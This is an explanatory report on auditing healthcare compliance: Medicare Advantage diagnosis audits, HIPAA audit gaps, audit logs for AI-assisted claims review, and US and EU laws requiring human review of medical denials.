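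Asking for the original evidence is the hardest check to cheat. A buyer could ask for the penetration test report, or for a list exported directly from the supplier's systems showing when recent leavers' accounts were closed. When buyers asked DeepDelver's company for documents like these, it could not produce them, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. Questioning all 200 suppliers would take the bank 400 hours at two hours each, so it would have to concentrate on those that hold its most sensitive data.

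DeepDelver's company also accidentally ran something like a planted-error test. It knew that some of its employees had not done their training, and the audit found no problem. That result would not prove that the auditor did nothing. If Delve had marked the training as complete, an auditor who worked only from Delve's dashboard could have tested those records carefully and still missed the error. To catch it, the auditor would have had to contact the employees or check the training system directly.

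### What depends on the allegations

If the allegations are true, the auditors' signatures gave buyers no assurance, and hundreds of companies need new audits. Some of those companies could still be secure, since a start-up can encrypt its databases properly and still have a worthless report, but nobody would know which ones. Mondaq's lawyers relay a warning from other observers that companies that relied on flawed reports could be liable for them. A healthcare supplier could have been handling patients' records without protections that HIPAA requires, and its private report would not shield it from action by the health department.

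Even if the allegations are false or exaggerated, Delve's own statements describe an arrangement that makes an auditor's independence hard to verify. Delve sells the software, helps set up the controls, organises the evidence, provides a draft of the report and can introduce the auditor. In March, it promised that customers would now be able to read its communications with auditors, which implies that they could not read some of the earlier ones.

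An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one software company also has a reason not to fail them, because the software company can send future clients elsewhere. The clinicians in the Medicare pilot face a similar financial pressure, but towards denial, because their employers lose money when they approve a flagged request. Delve's free repeat audits don't remove the pressure on auditors, since Delve still refers the customer and presumably pays for the audit. A customer can avoid this conflict of interest by hiring an auditor that Delve did not recommend, which Delve says its customers have always been free to do.

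## Federal audits of Medicare diagnosis codes and HIPAA compliance

Medicare pays the insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, and the insurers themselves report who is sick. Suppose Medicare pays $9,000 a year for a healthy 75-year-old woman and $12,000 if she has heart failure. The insurer gains $3,000 by reporting the diagnosis, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) checks some diagnoses against patients' medical records.

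KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in Medicare Advantage at $23.9 billion in 2026, or 5.7% of what the plans received. As in traditional Medicare, the total includes payments with missing paperwork as well as fraudulent ones.

### From a diagnosis to an overpayment

CMS calls these audits Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). Each one covers a single contract between CMS and an insurer. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) describes the procedure for auditing 2024 payments, which depended on diagnoses from 2023 visits.

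CMS starts with members whose diagnoses affected the payment, leaving out some groups, such as people in hospice care. Two statistical models predict how much an audit would lower each member's risk score, which adjusts the payment for health. CMS keeps only the members whom at least one model ranks in the top quarter nationally. The members kept from each contract form its sampling frame. CMS randomly picks 200 members from each of the ten largest frames and 100, 50 or 35 from each of the others, depending on size.

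The insurer then has from 18 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 to send in records. Each audited diagnosis needs one valid record, meaning a signed note of a face-to-face visit in 2023 with an eligible clinician. The insurer may send up to two records per diagnosis on average. If an outpatient note is unsigned, the clinician can sign a CMS form to make up for it.

A certified medical coder, trained to translate clinical notes into standard diagnosis codes, reads every valid record. If the insurer reported an acute stroke but the note mentions only a "history of stroke", the coder should reject the diagnosis, because a past stroke has a different code. A second coder then reads the record, and if the two disagree, a third decides.

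This sequence protects the insurer better than the taxpayer. Suppose each coder independently misjudges 5% of diagnoses. A supported diagnosis fails only if two coders reject it, which happens about 0.5% of the time. An unsupported diagnosis passes if the first coder accepts it, so about 5% get through. The insurer can also send a second record, which gives it another chance to have the diagnosis accepted.

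CMS recalculates each sampled member's risk score from the diagnoses that the coders confirmed, works out what it should have paid, and subtracts that from what it did pay. An insurer that disagrees has 60 days to appeal, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026). It can dispute the coders' findings or the payment calculation, but only with records that passed CMS's first checks. Insurers have staff and lawyers to handle appeals, so a wrongly rejected diagnosis is much more likely to be appealed than a patient's wrongly denied claim, but nobody appeals a diagnosis that the coders wrongly accepted.

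### How one coding mistake becomes $600,000

CMS could ask an insurer to repay only the errors in the sample. If 10 of 100 sampled members each had a $3,000 error, the insurer would owe $30,000. Extrapolation instead uses the sample to estimate the overpayment for everyone in the frame:

estimate = N × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

*N* is the number of members in the frame, *n* is the number in the sample, and each *e* is the overpayment for one sampled member. CMS's own method averages changes in risk scores instead of dollars, but it scales up an error in the same way. The ten errors average $300 per sampled member, so with 20,000 members in the frame, the estimate is $6 million.

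Suppose the coders also wrongly reject one supported diagnosis worth $3,000. That adds $30 to the average and $600,000 to the estimate, because each sampled member stands for 200 people. An auditor can be more cautious and demand only the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval. With a 90% interval, the demand would be about $3.0 million without the mistake and $3.5 million with it. The insurer would owe much less than the full estimate, but the mistake would still cost it about $470,000.

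A wrongly accepted diagnosis lowers the estimate by the same $600,000. If 90 of the 100 diagnoses are supported, the error rates above imply about 0.4 wrong rejections and 0.5 wrong acceptances per audit, so the errors roughly cancel out over many audits. If 30 diagnoses are unsupported, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by more than four to one, and the estimates will usually be too low. These averages don't help an insurer whose audit contains a wrong rejection, which is why the appeal matters.

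The health department's inspector general examined diagnoses of acute stroke that had no matching hospital record, according to Mondaq's *OIG Focuses On Prevention In New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report*. Such diagnoses are suspicious because a person having a stroke normally goes to hospital. The medical records did not support the diagnosis for any of the 97 sampled members. Extrapolating from that sample, the inspector general estimated $462 million in potential overpayments for 2021.

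A random sample of suspicious stroke codes can support an estimate for suspicious stroke codes, but not for diagnoses in general. Mondaq's article calls extrapolation from such a targeted group "statistically questionable", which would be a sound objection if the inspector general had applied the result to diagnoses in general. If this was a simple random sample, 97 failures out of 97 would be strong evidence that at least 97% of the targeted group was unsupported. Similarly, CMS's audits can produce an estimate for the top quarter of members that its models select, but not for the other members.

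### The 2025 plan to audit every contract

In May 2025, CMS (2025) announced that it would audit all eligible contracts for each payment year, increasing the number from about 60 to about 550. CMS planned to use new technology to flag unsupported diagnoses and have coders check the flags by hand. It also planned to increase its coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025 and finish the audits for payment years 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. The last significant recovery had followed the audit of payments from 2007.

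The plan depended on the extra coders. If 550 contracts all had full-size samples, one year's audits would cover about 35,000 members, or about 210,000 records at three diagnoses per member and two records per diagnosis. At an hour per record, 40 coders working 150 hours a month would need almost three years for the first reading alone, while 2,000 would need about three weeks. It is unclear whether CMS reached 2,000 coders.

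Insurers complained about the pace, and CMS changed parts of the plan. In the memo *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026), then the CMS official in charge of the audits, said CMS would restore the five-month period for insurers to send records, which it had cut to three months. He also described the technology more cautiously, as an AI tool to support coders. Human coders would make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, and CMS would fully test the tool first.

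That promise covers only decisions against the insurer, so it would allow the tool alone to confirm a diagnosis, much as WISeR vendors can approve a request without a clinician. The August 2026 instructions go further and have a coder read every valid record. However, a support tool could weaken the protection of having up to three coders. If it highlights "history of stroke" for all three and leaves out a later note about a new stroke, all three may make the same mistake. In the worst case, where the coders always err together, the rate of wrong rejections would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

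### The ruling against the 2023 rule

CMS had based its plan on a 2023 rule that let it extrapolate audit results from payment year 2018 onwards. The rule also ended the fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction meant to allow for coding errors in traditional Medicare. Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had not followed the required notice-and-comment procedure. The court did not decide whether extrapolation without the adjuster was fair. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) describes the ruling as the latest stage of a 15-year dispute over extrapolation.

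The argument for the adjuster starts from how Medicare sets its payments to private plans. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a heart failure code, but only 80 have the illness, and those 80 cost an extra $3,750 each. That is $300,000 in total, or $3,000 per code, so Medicare pays private plans $3,000 for each heart failure code. A plan with 100 such codes, 20 of them unsupported, receives $300,000 and spends $300,000. If Medicare then audits the plan and takes back the money for the 20 unsupported codes, the plan is left with $240,000 for patients who cost $300,000.

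The argument for the adjuster holds only if traditional Medicare has a similar share of unsupported codes and the patients with those codes cost less to treat than patients whose codes are supported. If 5% of traditional Medicare's codes were unsupported and 20% of the plan's were, the adjuster should offset only part of the plan's errors. Opponents can also point out that Medicare requires plans to report only properly documented conditions, so an unsupported diagnosis breaks the rules however common such errors are elsewhere.

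The government appealed on 21 November 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists the case before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. CMS has said it will comply with the ruling in the meantime. Groom Law Group, in *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, took this to mean that audits already under way for 2019 would have to use the adjuster and could not extrapolate.

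CMS nevertheless designed the 2024 audits so that it could calculate an extrapolated amount. As of August 2026, it had not decided whether to collect that amount or only the overpayments for sampled members. The insurer in the example above would owe $6 million under the first option and $30,000 under the second.

In November 2026 CMS tried again to change the audit rule, as part of CRUSH, a much larger proposal against fraud and waste. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) describes the audit provisions as essentially the same as those the court had struck down. Under the proposal, CMS could extrapolate from payment year 2018 onwards and would not apply the adjuster. National Law Review's *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule* (2026) adds that the proposal would write into regulation the extraordinary circumstances that excuse an insurer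 from producing a record.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The comment period gives CMS a chance to fix the procedural fault, but insurers can still challenge the substance of a new rule. They may also object to applying it to payments from 2018, long before CMS proposed it.

CMS also wants to divide members into smaller groups and estimate the overpayment for each from a smaller sample, according to The Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). This could magnify coding mistakes, depending on how large each group is relative to its sample. If a sample of 35 people includes one wrongly rejected code worth $3,000, the mistake adds about $171,000 to the estimate for a group of 2,000, or $1.7 million for a group of 20,000.

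The audits are well behind the original timetable. CMS (2026) announced the start of the 2020 audits in March and the 2021 audits in May. CMS's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) Audit Schedule* lists January 2027 as the start of the 2022 audits, a year after CMS had meant to finish them. CMS expected to issue its first findings on 2018 payments in mid-2026, but by late November its target was the end of the year. Those payments were based on visits in 2017, so some insurers will be disputing findings about nine-year-old notes.

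Other federal actions have moved faster. In September 2026, the inspector general reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). In February, CMS threatened to stop new enrolments in Elevance Health's Medicare Advantage plans because of inaccurate data and unreturned overpayments. KFF Health News' *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe* reports that Elevance sent the government more than $342 million in May.

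### Eight of 180 HIPAA requirements

RADV audits check one narrow point about each diagnosis and attach a dollar amount to the result. The health department's HIPAA audits have a much wider subject but have covered little of it. Congress ordered periodic audits in 2009, and the department's Office for Civil Rights examined 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017.

In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that these audits had tested only 8 of 180 HIPAA requirements. Two of the eight covered administrative safeguards, such as assessing risks to patient data. None covered physical safeguards, such as locks on server rooms, or technical ones, such as controls on who can open a file, so a hospital could have met all eight while former employees could still log in.

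HIPAA requires organisations to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. This safeguard matters particularly for automated review, because an insurer needs such a record to show that a reviewer opened a patient's file before denying a claim. It was among the technical safeguards that the 2016 and 2017 audits did not test, so those audits could not show how many organisations had a working way to record activity.

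The Office for Civil Rights agreed to widen its audits but cited limited resources. It has since begun auditing 50 organisations, concentrating on the security requirements most relevant to hacking and ransomware. This is a better focus, but 50 is a tiny share of the organisations that HIPAA covers. In January 2025 the department also proposed requiring organisations to audit their own compliance with the security rule every year. Annual internal audits would reach many more organisations, but their value would depend on who did the audits and what evidence they kept. Because government audits are so sparse, buyers are left to rely on private HIPAA reports, such as those at issue in the Delve dispute.

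### What a record of AI-assisted review has to contain

An organisation is ready for an audit when it can show an outsider, from records it already has, that its controls worked. When a reviewer uses an AI tool, those records must let the outsider reconstruct what the tool produced and what the reviewer did with it. For example, if an insurer's tool reads a member's file and recommends keeping a diagnosis of heart failure, but a coder disagrees, the insurer would need to store the information shown in the table.

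| Record | In this case | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rules at the time | The clinical notes available that day and the coding guidelines then in force | Whether the decision was right on the evidence available |
| Tool version and settings | The model, its instructions and any score threshold | Whether other cases had the same fault |
| Output | "Keep", with the passage the tool cited | Whether the cited passage exists and supports the diagnosis |
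| Reviewer | The coder's identity and qualifications | Whether the person was competent to decide |
| Time spent | 11 minutes, with the pages opened | Whether a proper reading was possible |
| Decision and override | "Delete", against the tool's recommendation | How often people disagree with the tool, and who is right |
| Reasons | The cited note describes the patient's mother | Whether the coder examined this case |

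The insurer has to save the data and rules because both change. A clinic may correct a note months later, and CMS revises the formula that turns diagnoses into payments. For 2024, CMS blended two versions of the formula, so a diagnosis could raise the payment under one version but not the other. An auditor who applied today's rules to an old case could mark a correct decision as wrong.

The insurer has to keep the tool's original output, because a record of which version was used is not enough to recover what the coder saw. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. CMS says insurers must keep records for ten years so that the government can audit their payments. A log deleted after two years would not be available for an audit like the current one of 2018 payments.

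The time a coder spends on each decision is easy to record but harder to interpret. A two-second decision rules out a careful reading of a long file, but an 11-minute one might include ten minutes on the telephone. If managers start to reward longer times, coders can leave the file open without reading it. Recording which pages the coder opened, and in what order, makes the time more informative but also means closer surveillance of staff.

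Written reasons are more useful when they include a detail that the reviewer could have found only in the file, such as a mention of the patient's mother. A phrase like "insufficient evidence" is less useful because it would fit thousands of cases. If the tool drafts the reasons as well as the recommendation, even a specific reason is weak evidence of human work, so the log should record who wrote it. An insurer that asks coders for a judgment before they see the tool's recommendation should store that first judgment too.

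A bad review can still have a complete log. An auditor can use the log to find the cases worth examining, but someone who did not take part in the original decision then has to read some of the files and decide what the right answer was.

### How much a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor re-examines 60 of a coder's decisions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. The coder's true error rate could still be about 5%. If it were exactly 5%, each case would have a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance of 60 correct cases in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An unlucky auditor would see no errors that often. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate that fits a clean sample of *n* cases is

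p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for 60 cases. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Random cases examined, all correct | Error rate still possible | Wrong decisions possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | about 490 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |

The limits in the table are the highest rates that the sample cannot rule out. The true rate may well be much lower, or even zero. If the auditor had found one error in the 60 cases, the limit would have been about 8%.

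This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, 60 apparently clean cases would be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. If the auditor uses the same AI tool as the coder, both may miss the same omission in a summary.

Planted errors can test how reliably an auditor catches wrong decisions. Suppose a colleague slips 20 wrong decisions into the auditor's cases and the auditor catches 16, or 80%. If that is the true catch rate, finding no errors in a sample of 60 real cases would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, rather than 5%. The 80% figure is uncertain with only 20 planted errors, and planting more would make the estimate more precise.

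Planted errors are also efficient when real ones are rare. If only 1% of a tool's recommendations are wrong, 60 random cases will contain fewer than one wrong recommendation on average, which is too few to tell whether coders notice them. Planting 60 wrong recommendations tests the coders directly. However, invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Coders may always catch a stroke code in a healthy 30-year-old's file but miss a diagnosis that a later note rules out. An outside auditor should choose the planted cases, or at least approve them, because a company testing itself can make them easy.

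Neither test covers cases that never reached a coder. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 diagnoses, passes 9,000 as supported and sends the other 1,000 to coders. Finding no errors in 60 of the coders' decisions would not show how many of the 9,000 are unsupported. The insurer would need a separate random sample of those. If 60 sampled cases were all clean, more than 400 of the 9,000 could still be unsupported. With 300 clean cases, that upper limit would fall to about 90.

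CMS has the same problem with the models that choose its sampling frame. It partly addresses this by estimating the national rate of improper payments from a separate random sample, much as the IRS uses random audits to test its own selection. CMS could learn more by auditing a few members whom the models rank in the lower three-quarters of each contract. If their records contained almost as many errors as those in the top quarter, the models would be little better than random selection.

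### Guidance from the hospitals' accreditor

Hospitals and clinics write the records and supply many of the diagnoses that insurers report, and some use AI for this work too. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects and accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones.

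The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of their AI tools, protect patients' data, assess the tools for risk and bias, and train staff. It also advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to keep monitoring it after introducing it, because a tool that worked well elsewhere may do badly with local patients or after an update. It encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

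These recommendations are voluntary and general. A hospital could follow them by reviewing a coding tool every three months without deciding how many cases to read or which errors to plant. Under the sample arithmetic, a hospital that wants evidence that fewer than 1% of the tool's codes are wrong needs to read about 300 random cases and find no errors. Confidential reporting is useful for faults that people notice, but it cannot replace random checks for those they miss.

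### When logs become evidence

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for public money. "Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Former employees of healthcare companies have filed most of the suits over Medicare Advantage diagnoses, according to KFF Health News, and these suits have recovered more than CMS's audits. In January 2026 Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that it had billed for conditions patients did not have. Kaiser said it settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of litigation.

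Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* explains that several of these cases concern one-way reviews, in which an insurer searches old records only for diagnoses to add. An AI tool lowers the cost of such a search and can also find diagnoses that the insurer should remove. Suppose it reads 50,000 files and lists 2,000 unreported diagnoses and 1,500 reported ones with no apparent support. At $3,000 each, adding the first group would bring in $6 million, and deleting the second would cost $4.5 million. If staff work through only the first list, the log will contain both lists and show that they ignored the second.

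The second list gives the insurer a reason to check for overpayments, though it doesn't prove that the insurer owes $4.5 million. Some flags will be false positives, and if 900 of the 1,500 are correct, the overpayment is $2.7 million. Federal law requires the insurer to return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, and knowingly keeping the money can also violate the False Claims Act. The insurer would be in a good position to defend itself if its coders had examined all 1,500 flags, deleted 900 diagnoses and recorded specific reasons for keeping the other 600, even if a court later disagreed about some of the diagnoses it kept. Its position would be weaker if the log showed that one employee had cleared all 1,500 flags in an hour, an average of 2.4 seconds each.

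Reasons recorded at the time are especially important evidence. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a company's liability depends on what it actually believed when it submitted a claim, so it cannot escape liability by having its lawyers find a reasonable interpretation of the rules afterwards. A coder's note explaining why a diagnosis seemed valid can therefore help show that a mistake was honest, while a manager's message telling coders to ignore the deletion list could badly damage the company's defense.

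This gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs and test their tools less. An insurer that plants 100 errors and finds that its coders miss half of them has created evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. But keeping no record is a poor defence. Employees who used the tool can still testify about how it worked, and a company that chose not to test it may have to explain why that was not deliberate ignorance. A failed test does the most harm when the company records the result and changes nothing. If the company retrains its coders, rechecks the affected diagnoses and returns the money it was not owed, it can use the same records as evidence that it acted on what it found.

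## Laws that require a person to make or review the decision

California law, Arizona law and the federal Medicare Advantage rules require a clinician to take part in medical denials. In the EU, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation address human involvement in many other kinds of decision. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and what they expect of the reviewer, but none sets a minimum time for reading a patient's file. A log showing that a doctor signed a denial in five seconds is most damaging to an insurer where the law required the doctor to do more than sign.

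### California's list of what a reviewer must consider

*California SB 1120* (2024) covers health plans and health insurers that decide, before, during or after treatment, whether care is medically necessary. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. The law bars software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

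The ban does not mention approvals, but the law's next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. A strict reading would stop a tool from approving a request by itself. That reading seems unlikely to prevail, because another part of the law lets a plan's ordinary staff approve requests.

"Delay" is also hard to interpret. Suppose a tool approves simple requests in seconds and puts the rest in a queue for four days. Patients in the queue wait because of the tool, but the law gives a plan up to five business days to decide an ordinary request. A regulator would probably accept the queue, since otherwise insurers could hardly use software to sort requests.

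SB 1120 regulates the tool as well as the reviewer. The tool may not base its determination solely on a group dataset, which would rule out a recommendation based only on how long similar patients stayed in a nursing facility. The plan must periodically review the tool's accuracy and let state regulators inspect the tool.

A denial letter must give the clinical reasons, and the treating doctor's copy must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call and ask what that person read. The state can fine a health plan for each failure, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Wilfully violating the state's main health plan law, which SB 1120 amended, is a crime, according to CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024).

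### Arizona's test of independent judgment

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect at the start of July 2026. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the denial. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

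The law does not mention AI. An earlier version from the Arizona Legislature would have banned the use of AI in any denial that involved medical judgment, including decisions that a treatment was experimental. The final version covers fewer denials, but it also applies to a medical director who approves a nurse's recommendation without independent judgment. The Arizona Medical Association welcomed the law in *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) as a ban on AI as the "final decision-maker". That describes the law's purpose fairly, though a tool may still recommend every denial if the medical director makes an independent judgment each time.

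Unlike California, Arizona does not list what the reviewer must consider. A director who glanced at the diagnosis code as well as the tool's recommendation could also claim not to have relied "solely" on the recommendation.

HB 2175 contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on the state's general powers over insurers. Arizona has also dropped its requirement that the medical director sign a written refusal of prior authorization. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that since September 2025 the insurer only has to keep an internal record of who was responsible. A patient may not see the name, though a regulator can still find it. Another Arizona bill would require insurers to report denial data to the state. In March, the Arizona Medical Association's *Arizona Legislature Advances Insurance Reforms on Prior Authorization and Claims Denials*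 (2026) called the bill's prospects promising.

### Medicare Advantage's rules on individual patients

Federal rules cover private Medicare plans (Medicare Advantage) in every state, so they govern the treatment of far more older patients than any one state's law could. According to Ziegler (2026), UnitedHealthcare has 29% of Medicare Advantage members and Humana has 18%.

The current federal regulation, published on eCFR, requires plans to decide whether care is medically necessary using Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. A separate rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review a case before the plan denies it on medical grounds. The reviewer must have a current licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria.

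CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains how these rules apply to software. A plan may use a tool to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. Where Medicare lets plans write their own coverage criteria, the plans must publish them, and a tool may not change them over time.

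When a plan ends coverage of a patient's nursing facility or home health care, she can file a fast appeal. CMS notes that the plan then has to prove that ending coverage was correct. This is an unusual advantage for the patient, who does not need to know what the tool predicted or how long the doctor spent on the case. If she doesn't appeal, the plan does not have to prove its decision was correct unless CMS audits it.

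### The EU AI Act's duty to design for oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools according to their purpose. For uses it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the tool's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design it so people can oversee it effectively. Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

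Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, and only some of the uses in this field are on the high-risk list. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the relevant entries. One covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Michigan's fraud software would fall under that entry. Another covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A tool that decides whether to pay a medical bill does not obviously do either, so a private insurer's claims software would probably be outside the list.

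The Act's preamble also excludes tools provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The preamble says that tools for tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement tools, which would leave out most software for choosing whom to audit. A system like the one the IRS uses to check the Earned Income Tax Credit would be a borderline case, because it can stop a low-income family from receiving a benefit.

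The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) should settle some of these questions. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that only works out which official should assess a benefit application is not high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a tool counts as high-risk, so an authority cannot avoid the rules simply by adding a reviewer.

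The duties have not started yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by the start date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

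Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where managers set the workload. A provider could perhaps comply by displaying a warning, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a discriminatory tool still shifted the choices of bankers and HR staff who had been warned about it.

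A breach would also be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that showing a reviewer relied too much on a tool requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that. Evidence about the tool's design is easier to obtain. An inspector could check whether the screen shows the source documents, or whether rejecting a recommendation takes more steps than accepting it.

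### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both private insurers and public bodies. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as refusing a medical claim often does. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A person affected under the contract or consent exception can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

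Under EU guidelines, an organization can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on an automated decision if that person has no real influence over it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

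The Court's main concern was that borrowers would otherwise have nobody to question. The agency could claim it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The same problem arises when an insurer buys its scores from a vendor. Suppose a vendor marks 1,000 claims for denial and the insurer's doctors deny 980 of them. After the ruling, the vendor could be responsible for an automated decision even though a doctor handled every claim.

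The Court did not say what share of scores a lender must follow to count as drawing "strongly" on them. A share alone would be a poor test, for the same reason that the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén was hard to interpret. A regulator would have to look at what else the doctors read and whether they had time to read it.

The GDPR makes it easier for a person to get this evidence than the other laws do. An organisation must be able to show that it complies, and the person can request meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may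 see.

### A denial signed after five seconds

Ana, an invented patient, is in a rehabilitation centre after breaking her hip. Her insurer's tool compares her with past patients and predicts a stay of 14 days. On day 14 it recommends ending coverage, although her physiotherapist wrote that morning that she still could not get to the bathroom alone. A doctor at the insurer opens the case and clicks "deny" five seconds later, which is enough time to read about 20 words at 240 words a minute.

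The table applies each law to Ana as if she were a patient under it.

| Law | Did the denial break it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Yes, if the doctor did not consider her history and her own clinicians' advice, or if the tool used only data about other patients | Log of the pages he opened, and the tool's inputs |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, if he relied only on the tool | The same log, his testimony, and how often he disagrees with the tool |
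| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, if nobody reassessed her before the plan sent the notice ending coverage | Date and content of her last assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, because the duties have not begun and a private insurer's claims tool is probably not on the list | For a public body's tool from December 2027, its design documents and the reviewers' training and authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the doctor had no real influence and none of the exceptions applies | What he could see and change, and how often doctors follow the tool |

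Five seconds is strong but not conclusive evidence in each case. The doctor may have read Ana's file the previous evening and reopened it only to record his decision, so an investigator would need the logs of every session in which he opened it. The insurer might also argue that the 20 words he read were a summary of her condition. That defence would be weak in California, where he had to consider three kinds of information, and slightly better in Arizona, where he only had to avoid relying solely on the tool.

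Ana would probably get help fastest under Medicare Advantage. In a fast appeal, the physiotherapist's note would make it hard for the plan to prove that she no longer needed care. SB 1120's penalties go to a state fund, so a fine on the insurer would not pay for Ana's next two weeks of rehabilitation. She could still challenge the denial through the state's ordinary complaint procedures.

If Ana had fully recovered by day 14, the denial would have been right, and she would probably lose a Medicare appeal. The denial would still break the California and Arizona laws, because they require a proper review whatever the result. The laws are therefore useful against an insurer whose tool is usually right, but less useful to a patient when the reviewing doctor reads the whole file carefully and reaches the wrong conclusion.

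### How insurance examiners check

A patient rarely sees an insurer's logs, so state regulators do most of the checking. In a market conduct examination, examiners ask an insurer for its records, draw a sample of decisions and read the files. California's regulator must also review compliance with SB 1120 during its periodic survey of each health plan and discuss it in the survey report.

A regulator can detect unread files with a much smaller sample than it needs to detect wrong decisions. Suppose an insurer's doctors open the medical record in only half of their denials. If examiners pick ten denials at random and can see which pages the doctors opened, they have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one unread file. They do not need a clinician to judge whether the denials were correct. If the insurer gives them only the letters and signatures, all ten files may look properly reviewed.

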